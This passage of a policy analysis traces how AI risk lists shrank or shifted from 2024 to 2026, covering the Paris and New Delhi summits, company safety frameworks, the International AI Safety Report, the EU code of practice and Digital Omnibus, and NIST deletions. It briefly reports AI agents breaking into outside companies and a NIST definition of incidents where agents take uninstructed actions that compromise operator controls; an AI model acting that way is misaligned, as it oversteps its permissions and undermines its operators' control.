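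The number of Paris signatories rose because countries kept joining. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 on the day, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* later gave 61. New Delhi attracted even more support, but Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. A government risks little by endorsing an undemanding text, so a long list of signatories is poor evidence of agreement about AI risk.

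### How France built the agenda

France co-chaired the Paris summit with India and took advice from a steering committee of about 30 countries and international institutions, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*. A separate working group on governance spent seven months looking for points of consensus. It had 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups as members, according to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Its subjects included technical standards and safety frameworks, so safety was part of the preparations.

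The Paris summit was also much larger than the first one, with more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. The British hosts had limited Bletchley to 100 people from about 30. CSIS notes that the larger size made consensus much harder but suited France's aim of attracting investment. The French government announced commitments of more than €109 billion. Size alone doesn't explain the missing warnings, though, because China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria had all accepted the Bletchley wording, and France could have proposed it again.

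The organisers argued for a broader agenda on the grounds that AI was about to change whole societies and everyone should have a say in how. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, introduced it as an event about the future of those societies. Macron told the delegates that France wanted "just and open access to these innovations for the entire planet", according to The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). For a country with little computing power, exclusion from AI is a more immediate problem than the predicted risk of a model escaping human control.

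Paris produced some practical results on these subjects. The signatories agreed to launch a platform and incubator for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. The International Energy Agency announced an observatory for the electricity that AI uses. *AI Action Summit in Paris*, by Müller and Spielkamp, who run the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, credited the summit with putting the sustainability of AI itself on the international agenda and predicted that it would stay there. That prediction has proved partly true, as the New Delhi declaration has a passage on energy-efficient AI but does not mention climate change or carbon emissions.

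These gains justify adding subjects to the agenda, but they don't explain why severe risks had to be removed. The Bletchley Declaration covered both catastrophic harm and everyday concerns such as privacy in a few pages.

### What happened to the first Safety Report

The Seoul ministers had asked for the final version of an international scientific report on AI risks before the Paris summit. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out on time, in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the work, and nearly 100 experts contributed. The report examined, among other dangers, whether general-purpose AI could contribute to catastrophic misuse or escape human control.

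Governments had commissioned the report as a shared assessment of the evidence, but it had little visible influence on the leaders' statement they signed, which did not address its most serious subjects. The report was discussed mostly at the summit's side events, about 100 of them over ten days. CSIS describes Bengio as "omnipresent" at these events and reports that some dealt specifically with loss of human control. Attendees could learn a great deal about severe risks, but they were not negotiating the statement.

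### What Vance and Macron said

J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, rejected the earlier summits' focus on safety. He told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", according to an Associated Press report carried by The Journal. He also criticised the EU's data protection law and its Digital Services Act, which he said forced American companies to police "so-called misinformation".

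The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation that restricts speech. The think tank favours "permissionless innovation", or letting people try a technology without first proving that it is safe. That approach works best when a failure is small enough to correct afterwards, so it does not address the concern raised at Bletchley about failures that might be catastrophic.

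Vance did recognise some dangers. DW reported that he accused authoritarian governments of using AI for censorship and surveillance, and warned that countries relying on their cheap systems would be "chaining" themselves to a master who wanted to seize their information infrastructure. On this view, the main risk from AI is that a hostile state controls it. The American testing centre's mandate reflects the same concern.

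Macron was less hostile to safety but also emphasised growth. He called for less red tape while still arguing for trustworthy AI. He described a European model for AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, whereas CSIS points out that the EU had until then built its approach around fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness. He also used the slogan "plug baby, plug" to promote French nuclear power as a source of electricity for data centres.

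### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The American government gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that the government objected to the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The New Delhi declaration, which the Trump administration endorsed, supports that account. It does not mention gender or cultural diversity, refers repeatedly to national sovereignty or national laws, and presents its initiatives as voluntary.

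Britain's stated objection was almost the reverse. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it did not provide enough "practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was not objecting to every environmental commitment.

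Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street denied it was following the United States, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

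The official British reason for refusing to sign the Paris declaration is plausible, especially as the government renamed its AI Safety Institute to emphasise security three days later. But it is hard to reconcile with Britain's later endorsement of the New Delhi text, which has no more detail on national security than the Paris one and proposes even less global governance. Either the government had lowered its standard by then, or the content of the Paris declaration was not its only reason for refusing. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, which suggests but doesn't prove that it was following American policy.

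### How critics and defenders judged Paris

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by the company. He cited the Safety Report and asked governments to make companies' safety plans transparent by law and to help measure dangers such as cyber attacks, weapons and autonomous AI. The Paris declaration did neither. The case for a transparency law grew stronger a year after the summit, when Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause development and no law prevented it.

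The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was too vague. Euronews (2025) contrasted the earlier summits' attention to potential harm with a French event that was "open for business". Some European officials doubted the value of the summit series and told CSIS that they might ask for it to end.

Not everyone who thought the summit had failed wanted the earlier list of risks restored. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats, but still considered the summit a missed opportunity for global governance. Amodei, who also criticised the summit, wanted governments to measure the catastrophic dangers that these three thought had already received too much emphasis.

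### Whether companies kept the Seoul promise

Companies kept more of their Seoul promises than governments did. Sixteen developers agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR recorded that four more companies joined later.

An early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven published frameworks from these twenty companies. Ten came from the original sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft. METR listed IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no qualifying framework.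 Mistral is the leading AI developer in France, which hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked each of the sixteen companies against every part of the commitment. It found that six had complied fully, four had complied partly and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The group's announcement, reposted by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), lists Meta and xAI among the companies that missed at least part of the commitment, although both had published frameworks.

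The deadline probably led some companies to publish sooner, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all released their first frameworks in February 2025. Progress slowed after the deadline. In December 2025, METR still listed six signatories without a framework, including the same four from the original group. The next summit's declaration set no comparable deadline.

The companies could also choose which risks their frameworks covered, because the Seoul commitments concerned severe risks in general, without a fixed list. OpenAI could therefore drop persuasion from its framework two months after Paris without breaking its promise to have one.

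### The narrower Safety Report of 2026

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in 2025, had separate sections on thirteen risks. The second, published in February 2026, has separate sections on eight. Six risks lost their section, and one new risk, the loss of human autonomy, gained one.

| Risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from fake content, including crime | Own section | Own section |
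| Manipulation | Own section | Own section |
| Cyber attacks | Own section | Own section |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Own section | Own section |
| Unreliable systems | Own section | Own section |
| Loss of control | Own section | Own section |
| Effects on the labour market | Own section | Own section |
| Bias | Own section | None |
| Unequal capacity for AI research between countries | Own section | None |
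| Market concentration | Own section | None |
| Environment | Own section | None |
| Privacy | Own section | None |
| Copyright | Own section | None |
| Human autonomy | None | Own section |

Bengio and colleagues explain that the new edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They cite the Bletchley Declaration's distinction between frontier risks and broader concerns such as fairness and privacy, and intend their work to complement other assessments of those broader concerns, including those by a new UN scientific panel on AI. They do not claim that the six risks have become smaller.

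Strictly speaking, this is not a removal. The report is a review of evidence by independent scientists, and its section on bias did not oblige any company or government to act. A shorter list also lets the scientists examine each remaining subject more closely, and readers interested in copyright can consult a specialist.

The change still affects official recognition of privacy risks. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU said they would use assessments such as this report to "guide and align" their policies. The report no longer gives them a current international summary of the evidence on AI and privacy. The 2025 text remains available but will become outdated.

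A narrower scope amounts to removal in practice only if no other body takes over the work. The UN panel could do so if it reviews these subjects regularly and governments use the results. The New Delhi declaration, which came out in the same month as the second report, is not a substitute because it touches on only two of the six subjects, energy use and unequal access to AI. The declaration does not mention bias, privacy, copyright or market concentration, and the report has no section on any of them.

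The Paris summit widened the agenda to include market concentration and the environment but left out the severe risks. A year later, the Safety Report kept the severe risks but dropped its sections on market concentration and the environment. A country would have had to follow both to stay informed about both kinds of risk, because the summits covered little about weapons or loss of control after 2024 and the report covered much less about social harms after 2025.

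### What returned in late 2026

Severe risks returned to high-level diplomacy in September 2026, outside the summit series. On 23 September, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned the UN Security Council about the dangers of AI in a briefing, the Associated Press reported. Two days later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China on AI. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

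Both meetings came soon after the summer's break-ins by AI agents and OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, which suggests that these events had more influence than the earlier declarations. A government that dismisses "AI safety" as a slogan can still want a way to reach a rival quickly when an AI system attacks computers across a border.

The incident channel could be more useful in an emergency than any of the four declarations, but it involves only two countries, whereas governments without leading AI companies helped write the lists at Bletchley and Seoul. The channel is also poorly suited to harms such as bias and loss of privacy, which usually build up through many small decisions and rarely produce a single incident that one president would report to another.

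## Which risks did the European Union make optional, postpone or keep?

The European Union kept harmful manipulation on its compulsory list of risks for the most advanced AI models, but removed large-scale discrimination. Under the final code of practice, a developer must consider discrimination but may conclude that it is not a systemic risk. EU legislators have postponed the AI Act's rules on hiring and credit-scoring systems to December 2027, so for now neither set of rules reliably covers biased decisions by AI. Over the same period, they toughened the law on AI-generated sexual images.

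### The list in four versions

The European Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to write the code of practice. They published three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025.

A company that signs the code's safety chapter must fully assess every compulsory risk. In the table, "consider" means the company must look at the risk but may decide it is not systemic. "Optional" means the drafters only suggested looking at it.

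| Risk | First draft (14 Nov 2024) | Second draft (19 Dec 2024) | Third draft (11 Mar 2025) | Final text (10 July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| CBRN weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
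| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Consider |
| Privacy | Optional | Consider | Optional | Consider |
| Child sexual abuse material, intimate images | Undecided | Consider | Optional | Consider |

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six compulsory risks, including "large-scale illegal discrimination". CDT (2024), a digital rights group, asked the drafters to broaden that entry. It warned that "large-scale" could make small minorities a low priority, and that it was not yet clear exactly how discrimination law applies to general-purpose AI. The drafters kept both "large-scale" and "illegal".

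The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) introduced a lower tier of risks. Signatories would "commit to treating" five risks as systemic but only "commit to considering" others, such as privacy. According to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, the practical difference was unclear and the ranking was at odds with the importance of fundamental rights in the Act. The lower tier was still an improvement for privacy, because the first draft had merely allowed companies to identify further risks.

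In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination and the other rights risks to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration". Sixteen organisations and individuals protested in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen. They pointed out that outside evaluators would examine only the risks a company had selected. A company that left out discrimination would therefore also avoid an independent check on it.

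Manipulation remained a compulsory risk throughout, but the drafters narrowed its definition. In November 2024 it included misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". The final definition covers strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, particularly in long conversations where people cannot detect the influence. It excludes most ordinary false content and is much closer to what the persuasion experiments measured.

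### Why discrimination moved and manipulation stayed

The drafters defended the third draft with three arguments, which the 5Rights letter sets out and tries to rebut. The best one relied on the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A weak model can be just as biased as a strong one, so discrimination does not clearly depend on high capability, whereas manipulation probably does. In December, the drafters had already attributed manipulation to capabilities such as persuasion, and discrimination to models' "propensities", or tendencies.

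But the same definition lists harm to fundamental rights among the effects that can make a risk systemic. In a letter reported on 25 March 2025, several of the politicians who had negotiated the Act expressed "great concern" about the code. They included the European Parliament's lead negotiators and representatives of the Spanish presidency, which had negotiated for the member states. According to the 5Rights letter, they thought a risk's reach or foreseeable effects were enough to make it systemic, without a further test of severity. Their view is good evidence of what legislators intended, but the drafters could not ignore the words "specific to", which are also in the law.

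The second argument was that harm to people's rights arises mostly when somebody builds a model into a product, so the product's maker should deal with it. This is partly true, since a test of a general model cannot show how an employer will use its scores. However, the maker of a hiring tool may not be able to find or correct a bias that the model learned in training. The drafters had warned in December that one model could pass on discriminatory patterns to many products. The argument also relied on the Act's rules for high-risk products, which legislators later postponed.

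The drafters also wanted to make compliance easy by building on companies' existing safety frameworks. The letter's signatories replied that only one of those frameworks set out to meaningfully address human rights or child abuse imagery. But the drafters did not simply copy companies' lists, since they kept manipulation, which most of the frameworks also left out. OpenAI's 2023 framework covered persuasion, and the drafters kept manipulation even after OpenAI had removed persuasion.

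Companies had some leverage over the drafters because the code is voluntary. Slaughter and May, a law firm, noted that several large developers had said they would not sign the previous version. The 5Rights signatories feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Even after the change, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that parts of the text were too complex, went beyond the Act and would use up limited risk-management resources.

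The American government was hostile to EU technology rules in general. MediaLaws recalled Vance's criticism of them and cited an expert on the drafting team who expected growing political pressure to "dilute or even eliminate" the AI Act. These pressures may have influenced the third draft, but no public evidence, including the industry paper's general complaint about burdens, shows that the drafters moved discrimination because of them.

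Other campaigners made the same objection as 5Rights. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, wrote that assessing serious risks to fundamental rights should not be optional. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in the drafting, thought the text was moving away from the spirit of the Act. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called the code an international outlier, citing that year's International AI Safety Report, which covered privacy and environmental risks. That comparison is now weaker because the report's 2026 edition has no section on either subject.

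Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) made the opposite complaint, that the third draft kept two of the "most problematic" categories on the list while reducing transparency, which it said would hurt smaller companies.

### How the final code deals with unlisted risks

The final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), partly reversed the March change. Signatories must always assess the four specified risks. They must also search for others, in three steps:

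1. The company compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on examples in the code, which include discrimination, privacy, the environment and child sexual abuse material.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on that list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic. Those risks then require the same kind of assessment as the four specified ones.

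The second step gives companies a lot of discretion. The code treats three characteristics as essential to a systemic risk: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and it can spread at scale through the products built on a model. For example, a developer might find that its new model ranks women's job applications below equally good ones from men. If an older and much weaker model does the same, the developer can argue that the bias isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. It could then stop at the third step without testing the bias further under the code.

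The final code therefore restores the duty to consider discrimination but not the duty to assess it fully. For privacy and abusive imagery, it returns roughly to the second draft's position. ALLAI (2025), which took part in the drafting, and CSET both say that the final code has four risks that need particular attention or assessment in every case, plus a wider search for other risks.

Early signs suggest that the wider search adds little to companies' published lists. OpenAI's compliance document lists only the four specified risks. In August 2025, METR's template for companies always included those four and gave examples of others, such as economic security and concentration of power, but not discrimination. METR had removed the examples by November. A template is weak evidence of what companies do, and a developer might examine further risks in its confidential reports on individual models.

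The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, can push them to consider a wider range of risks, because signatories must take into account relevant information about risks that the office gives them. Following the code also does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, so the office could still argue that a company should have treated discrimination as a systemic risk.

### Who signed, and what they owe on manipulation

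By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the code, while Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Amazon also signed, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. By signing, Mistral committed to adopting a safety framework for any model with systemic risk. It had failed to publish such a framework in time for the Paris summit. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements but has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

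For manipulation, a signatory has to describe how the harm could happen, test the model, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before putting the model on the market. Testers must try at least as hard as a real manipulator would to draw out the model's abilities, and must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. Independent evaluators must also examine the model, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the signatory has searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

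These duties are stronger than those OpenAI imposed on itself when it dropped persuasion. However, the code requires a company to estimate when its models will reach a higher tier of risk only if it has defined tiers for that risk. OpenAI has defined none for manipulation, so this rule does not require it to forecast when its models might become dangerously manipulative.

A signatory must explain every update to its framework in a change log and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days. It cannot drop any of the four specified risks and still follow the code.

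The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and impose fines, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have announced any demand, decision or fine concerning manipulation so far. The closest public evidence comes from a meeting of a taskforce of signatories in March 2026. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the participants discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios and whether to combine companies' forecasts into an industry-wide estimate. The meeting was a consultation, so it does not show what the AI Office will accept.

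### The withdrawn liability directive

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022. It expected no agreement between the Parliament and the member states. The announcement came on the same day as Vance's speech in Paris, but the Commission must have prepared it earlier, so the timing doesn't show that Vance caused the withdrawal.

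The directive would have helped people sue when AI harmed them because somebody was at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, they could also have presumed that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. Both measures address the fact that a person rejected by an algorithm rarely knows how it works.

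The directive never became law, so its withdrawal ended no duties and was not a removal in the strict sense. The withdrawal still matters for the risks that the code had downgraded. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, covers software and compensates people for physical and psychological injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination as such. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to an employer once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, but the claimant first has to obtain those facts. The withdrawn directive could have made that easier.

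### When postponement becomes removal

The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk AI were due to begin. Legislators postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, the latest dates the Commission had proposed.

The postponed duties will begin on the new dates unless the Parliament and the member states pass another law to stop them, whereas a deleted risk stays off the list until someone persuades the list's owner to restore it. The delay also gives standards bodies more time to finish the overdue technical standards.

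The delay may permanently exempt some systems. Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer that buys recruitment software in mid-2027 could therefore use it for years without the new safeguards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

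Repeated delays could have the same effect for everyone. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies will be able to reuse the argument they made to win the first postponement. A second delay would not prove that legislators had abandoned the rules, but the evidence would be stronger if they also narrowed the list of high-risk uses or set no firm new date.

### The images that legislators banned

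The Omnibus also added AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery to the AI Act's prohibited practices, with the bans applying from 2 December 2026. In November 2024, the code's drafters did not know how to classify these risks, and four months later they made them optional. Fines for prohibited practices can reach 7 per cent of worldwide turnover or 35 million euros, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is less than half that.

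The bans are also simpler to apply than the code, because nobody has to show that the harm is specific to the most capable models. They may have been easier to agree on because an abusive image is itself evidence of the harm. Discrimination by a hiring system can usually be seen only by comparing its decisions about many people. The code no longer guarantees that kind of testing, and the Omnibus has delayed it.

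## What drives removal: politics, commerce or evidence?

Politics best explains the deletions that the White House ordered from NIST's guidance, while commercial pressure best explains the EU's delay to its high-risk rules and the promises that Google and Anthropic withdrew or weakened. New evidence explains very little. No list owner in these cases published a measurement showing that the risk had fallen, or said what result would put it back on the list. OpenAI's removal of persuasion is the hardest case to classify, because the company moved the subject to its other policies but made nobody responsible for measuring it before a release.

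### What each explanation predicts

If politics drives a removal, it should follow a change of government, the deleted words should match the winning party's platform, and nobody should cite a new measurement. If commerce drives it, the removal should save money or time, follow lobbying, and resemble what competitors are doing. If evidence drives it, the removal should come with a published measurement and a condition for relisting the risk. A fourth possibility is division of labour, in which the list's owner moves the risk to another policy or body and somebody there takes responsibility for it.

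These tests can't prove a motive, and one removal can pass several of them. Calling a removal political doesn't mean it was dishonest, since a government may sincerely believe in the promise it is keeping.

| Change | Political | Commercial | Evidential | Division of labour | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion | Timing only | Saves testing; most rivals had no such category | No result cited | Other policies, but no test before release | Division of labour, incomplete |
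| OpenAI demotes nuclear risk | Timing only | Small saving at most | Obstacles to study cited; reviews promised | OpenAI keeps it and consults government | Evidential, in part |
| Google drops weapons pledge | Timing; appeal to democratic leadership | Opens a market; competition cited | None | None | Commercial |
| Anthropic weakens pause | No clear sign | Avoids delay; depends on rivals | None | None | Commercial |
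| White House orders NIST deletions | New government; fits party platform | No clear saving; industry defends framework | None | None | Political |
| UK institute drops bias | New government, but no matching promise | No clear sign | Growing security risks cited, not less bias | Other government programmes | Division of labour, incomplete |
| US institute loses "safety" | New government; complaint about censorship | Freedom for innovators promised | None | Same body keeps most of the work | Political |
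| Paris declaration omits severe risks | Same French president | Host wanted investment | Safety Report pointed the other way | None | Commercial, in part |
| EU code demotes discrimination | No clear sign | Drafters needed companies to sign | Legal argument, no measurement | High-risk rules, later postponed | Division of labour, later undermined |
| EU postpones high-risk rules | Some American pressure | Lower costs; open lobbying | Late standards cited, not lower risk | None | Commercial |

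### From the Republican platform to NIST

Donald Trump promised at a rally in Iowa to cancel President Biden's AI order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024). In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party (2024) called for AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Trump's order of January 2025, reproduced on govinfo, made "human flourishing" a goal of American AI policy, and by March, about eight months after the platform, the phrase was in NIST's agreement with its research partners.

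Each of the three subjects that the White House told NIST to delete (misinformation, diversity and climate change) corresponds to a wider promise in the party's platform. The platform's passage on AI does not name them, but elsewhere the party promised to defend free speech, cut funding for schools that push critical race theory and terminate the "Socialist Green New Deal". It is hard to think of a technical reason for grouping them, since a false news story, a biased hiring tool and a data centre's electricity use cause different harms and need different tests.

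NIST gives no technical reason either. On its web page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency promises to review regularly whether the text needs updating, but it attributes these deletions to the White House, not to such a review. NIST wrote the original after a formal request for information, three workshops and public comments on two drafts.

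The same administration has also added AI risks to official lists, which could suggest that it isn't simply hostile to them. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies defined an "SI control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition excludes cases where an attacker has tricked the agent. NIST had begun preparing before the summer's break-ins, with a workshop in May for more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) traces that work to the Action Plan, the document that ordered the deletions.

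This shows that the administration accepts new risks when it sees a security problem and has no political objection to naming it. Evidence appears to have influenced the additions more than the deletions, since the October practices came out soon after AI agents broke into outside companies.

### Why businesses defended NIST's framework

The public record suggests that companies did not want the deletions. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, encouraged use of the AI RMF in its 2025 submission on the Action Plan, according to Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI action plan takes shape*. MeriTalk's *Tech leaders tell Trump to keep AI regulations light* reported that two technology associations, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Alliance for Digital Innovation, asked for clear, risk-based rules. Both later signed the February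 2026 letter asking Commerce Secretary Lutnick to preserve the framework.

Lobbyists told Axios they feared the government would cut parts of the framework it considered "woke" (*Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework*, 2026). They accepted that agencies update guidance from time to time, but worried that a broad rewrite would disrupt their compliance work. A rewrite might also lead states to publish their own versions. A bank with customers across the country would then have to follow several lists instead of one, which would cost more than any deletion could save.

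However, the associations did not defend the three subjects, and they called the framework "the ideal vehicle" for the administration's priorities. Their letter therefore doesn't show that businesses minded losing the passages on bias or climate. A respondent to the White House consultation may also have requested the deletions. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* counted more than 8,700 comments by 18 March 2025, and the government had not yet published any of them.

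*The mirage of AI deregulation* (Nelson, 2026) fits the deletions better than a commercial explanation does. The article describes American policy as a form of "hyper-regulation" in which the executive uses research funding, immigration controls and investments in companies to promote some values over others. Trump's order on "woke AI" supports this view, because it gave new duties to companies that sell models to the government while NIST was under orders to delete old advice. Eurac Research's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the Action Plan as favouring the wealthiest technology companies. That is a fair reading of the plan's help for data centres and its resistance to state laws, but voluntary advice on measuring bias placed little burden on those companies.

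### The fight over misinformation research

The word "misinformation" had become a partisan issue before the White House ordered NIST to delete it. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting in 2020 and 2022 and reported some of them to social media companies. Republicans in Congress saw this as censorship on the government's behalf and subpoenaed the group's records. Conservative activists also sued.

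In June 2024 Stanford scaled back the observatory, and the partnership announced that it would not work on that year's election or later ones. The university denied giving in to outside pressure and said the observatory's founding grants were running out. Outside pressure and a lack of funding could both have contributed, because subpoenas and lawsuits are expensive to answer and may put off new donors.

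Later the same month, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* that two states and five social media users lacked standing because they had not shown that officials' demands caused platforms to remove their posts. After losing the case, opponents of the government's work on misinformation won the election five months later, which let them change the policy directly.

Evidence does not explain this deletion. The White House objected to the government naming the risk at all, and no measurement of harm could have answered that objection. It did not claim that AI had made false content less harmful, and neither the pressure on Stanford nor the Supreme Court case depended on how much harm such content does. Supporters of the deletion would say that they are defending free speech, whichever party benefits, and many of them no doubt are.

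### Incomplete handovers at OpenAI and in Britain

On 7 February 2025, in an update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among the risks that its framework "identifies and evaluates". It mentioned a coming revision with "refinements" to thresholds and safeguards, but did not suggest that it might delete a category. It published the revised framework, without persuasion, 67 days later.

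OpenAI's definition of severe harm may exclude persuasion on principle, whatever the tests show, so its defenders can argue that it needed no new evidence. That would not explain why OpenAI left persuasion out of its Research Categories. Thezvi reported that when he used o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to evaluate the company's argument, the output recommended putting persuasion there. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence, but it suggests the option was fairly easy to think of.

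There are some signs of a commercial motive. Thezvi traced the requirement that a harm be immediate or irremediable to Meta, a competitor. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained on X that OpenAI's new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He thought OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall that it had updated the document. Removing the persuasion category also fits a wider effort to make testing quicker. But OpenAI may have adopted Meta's criterion because it agreed with it, and no document shows that anyone at OpenAI dropped persuasion to save money.

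Lobbying disclosures don't help to settle whether politics, commerce or evidence drives removal. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, but it can change its own framework without anyone's permission.

OpenAI named other policies to deal with persuasion but no replacement for its tests before release, so the removal is best seen as shifting only part of the work to those policies.

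Britain's decision on bias has the same weakness, because the other programmes that Peter Kyle named do not test the most advanced models. The change of government seems a weak explanation for the decision. The Conservatives had created the institute and a Labour government changed its work, but Labour had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, which hardly suggests a wish to narrow the institute's work. The government may also have wanted to please Washington, but it did not mention this in its official explanation.

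### Lobbying in Brussels

Companies openly asked for the EU's delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission in a letter for a two-year pause on its rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. The digital industry was then spending about €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, according to an analysis of the EU's lobbying register by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

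In November the Commission proposed much of what the companies wanted, and the final law delayed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months. The companies did not get everything, because the duties for general-purpose models began on time. The Observer wrote in *Brussels relaxes AI rules as Trump plays up to tech titans* that the EU had "succumbed to fierce lobbying by big tech", though several signatories of the July letter were European manufacturers.

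The Commission was also open about its economic aims, presenting the delay alongside measures that it said could save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* traces the emphasis on competitiveness to a report that Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published in September 2024. American pressure may have added to the change, but it can't have started it, because the report came out before Trump's re-election.

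The strongest reason to doubt that commercial pressure drove the delay is that the technical standards were late. Companies would have struggled to prove compliance without them, so even a government with no interest in pleasing business might have granted more time. But there were commercial reasons for the delay as well as practical ones, and the companies' letter shows that they lobbied before the proposal was made.

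The delay also undermined the code's division of labour with the high-risk rules on discrimination. When the drafters demoted that risk in March 2025, they could reasonably rely on those rules to address it. Eight months later the Commission, a different body, proposed postponing them.

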